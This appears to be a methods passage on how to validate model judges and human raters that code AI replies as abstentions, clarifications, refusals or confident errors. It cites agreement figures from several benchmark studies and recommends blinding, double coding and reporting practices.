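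A model can code thousands of replies cheaply, and researchers usually validate it against human labels on a small sample. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues labeled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as full, partial or no abstention. They used half to tune their judge and the rest to test it. The table compares the three judges they tried. Precision is the share of a judge's reported abstentions that people also labeled as abstentions, and recall is the share of human-labeled abstentions that the judge found. The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

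| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Abstentions reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (chosen) | 88% | 86% | 83% | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% | 80 |

The judges are almost equally accurate, but two of them would undercount abstentions by about a fifth. The small model's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, which makes its overall rate more accurate but not its coding of individual replies.

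The check also left out the maths and science questions and the reasoning models, although the benchmark's most surprising result concerned reasoning models. It tested only whether the judge could recognize an abstention, not whether it could distinguish a useful request from a bare "I don't know".

Liang and colleagues checked a narrower task. They took 100 clarifications that a model had given after declining to answer. The judge, o4-mini, had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. Two people agreed on 94% of the clarifications, and o4-mini matched their final verdict on 86%. It tended to reject borderline clarifications that people found useful. This may be partly because the people judged whether a clarification was reasonable, while o4-mini compared it with a reference. Since every reply had declined to answer, the check doesn't show whether o4-mini would detect a false answer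 placed before a good question.

The choice of judge can matter far more than 86% agreement suggests. Of 174 clarifications of maths problems, o4-mini accepted 153 (88%), while the smaller model that Liang and colleagues used during training accepted 61 (35%). A strict judge is useful in training because it rarely rewards a bad clarification, but it would be a poor way to measure how often clarifications are good.

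An agreement rate also doesn't show which way a judge errs. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. But it marked right answers wrong in 10.8% of cases and wrong answers right in only 0.9%, so it would put GPT-4o's error rate at 38%, where people found 28%. It sometimes rejected answers that were accurate but not specific enough.

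Judges can also label too many replies as abstentions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a judge and one human annotator disagreed on 16 of 100 replies, and in 10 of those only the judge labeled the reply an abstention. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when AI agents should hold back from acting, the judge differed from the majority of three annotators on only 4 of 200 replies, though all four were false abstentions. Those annotators were co-authors of the paper, but in a second round with outside annotators the judge matched the majority on 78 of 80. The judge had instructions for each kind of case, and the researchers had revised them after it missed partial abstentions.

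The five model judges in Gulaya's study sometimes scored refusals above the required 1 out of 5. Of 192 refusals, 9.4% averaged 2 or more and 3.1% averaged 3 or more. Among refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 26.3% scored 2 or more. Sonnet often described plausible behavior before declining to predict, and the judges gave it credit for the description.

These judges ranked the replies very similarly (their rank correlations ran from 0.86 to 0.93), so their agreement didn't guard against the problem with refusals. Gulaya had also tested each judge on constructed replies with known scores. This caught some faults, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro giving an average of 1.2 out of 5 to correct answers padded with generic text. But none of the constructed replies was a refusal, so the test couldn't have revealed that problem. The later check found refusals by searching for set phrases, which may have missed some,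 and no human raters scored the replies.

Adding a second model judge is a weak safeguard because, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out, two model families can agree and both be wrong. A judge's mistakes can also be more common in one part of a test than another. If it is 95% accurate on full questions and 75% accurate on reduced ones, some of the apparent difference between them may come from the judge's errors. Testers should check the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of question and each adviser, because advisers that hedge more elaborately may get more undeserved credit.

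The judge's instructions need checking too. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, used a prompt from earlier work that puts clarifications, disclaimers and refusals in one "acceptable" class. The prompt defines three classes, but then tells the judge to try to fit each reply into "one of these two categories". Unlike a person, a model judge cannot ask a colleague what the prompt means and has only the text. They report no human check of the judge. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends finding the categories that a model confuses, having people work out why, revising the definitions and testing them on new replies. This reduced the targeted errors in two applications.

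### What raters can be kept from knowing

Testers can hide which adviser wrote a reply by removing names and shuffling the replies, although a distinctive style may still identify the adviser. In a telephone test, the caller knows whom she phoned, so someone else should code the transcript. Sadi and colleagues hid both the model and the label showing which version of the question it received.

Raters couldn't be blinded to the version of the question, because they have to read the question to judge the reply. Hiding the question wouldn't help much, since a reply such as "Which chief do you mean?" reveals what was missing. A rater who expects more errors on incomplete questions might therefore mark those replies more harshly.

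Testers can limit this bias by giving the full and reduced versions of a question to different raters, and by not telling the raters what result the testers expect. They can also have one person judge whether the advice is true and another find the qualifications, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong may search harder for a hedge to excuse it, or dismiss one that is there.

Testers control what a model judge sees. The prompt for AbstentionBench's judge included a label for whether the tested model *should* have abstained, and a warning that the label might be unreliable. The label could push the judge toward the expected verdict. Kirichenko and colleagues don't report how the judge did without the label, but testers can easily leave it out.

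### Practices worth adopting

Double coding should concentrate on borderline categories. If hedged errors make up 5% of replies, a random sample of 120 double-coded replies will contain only about six of them, too few to show whether raters agree. A second rater should code every reply that the first rater puts in a borderline category, such as a hedged error, a late correction or a false answer followed by a question. Testers should mix in a random sample of the other replies so that the second rater doesn't know which ones the first rater put in those categories.

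Someone who didn't train with the raters should also code a few dozen replies using only the written rubric. The two raters in the Sadi study might have kept agreeing with each other, but an outsider following the rubric would probably have coded the requests for clarification as abstentions. If the outsider's codes lead to a change in the definitions, testers should measure agreement again on new replies.

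Testers should publish the replies, each rater's original codes and the reason for every change. Sadi and colleagues did not record how disagreements should be settled, so their analysis uses one rater's labels for the replies that more than one rater coded. A record of those decisions would have shown which definitions were unclear.

Testers should report the rate of confident error under both a strict rule, which counts debatable replies as errors, and a lenient rule, which doesn't, because the two rates can differ a lot. If 15 of 100 replies are clearly confident errors and another 6 are debatable, the lenient rate is 15% and the strict rate is 21%. If one adviser does better than another under both rules, the choice of rule doesn't affect their ranking. If the ranking changes, testers should say so and publish the debatable replies that changed it.
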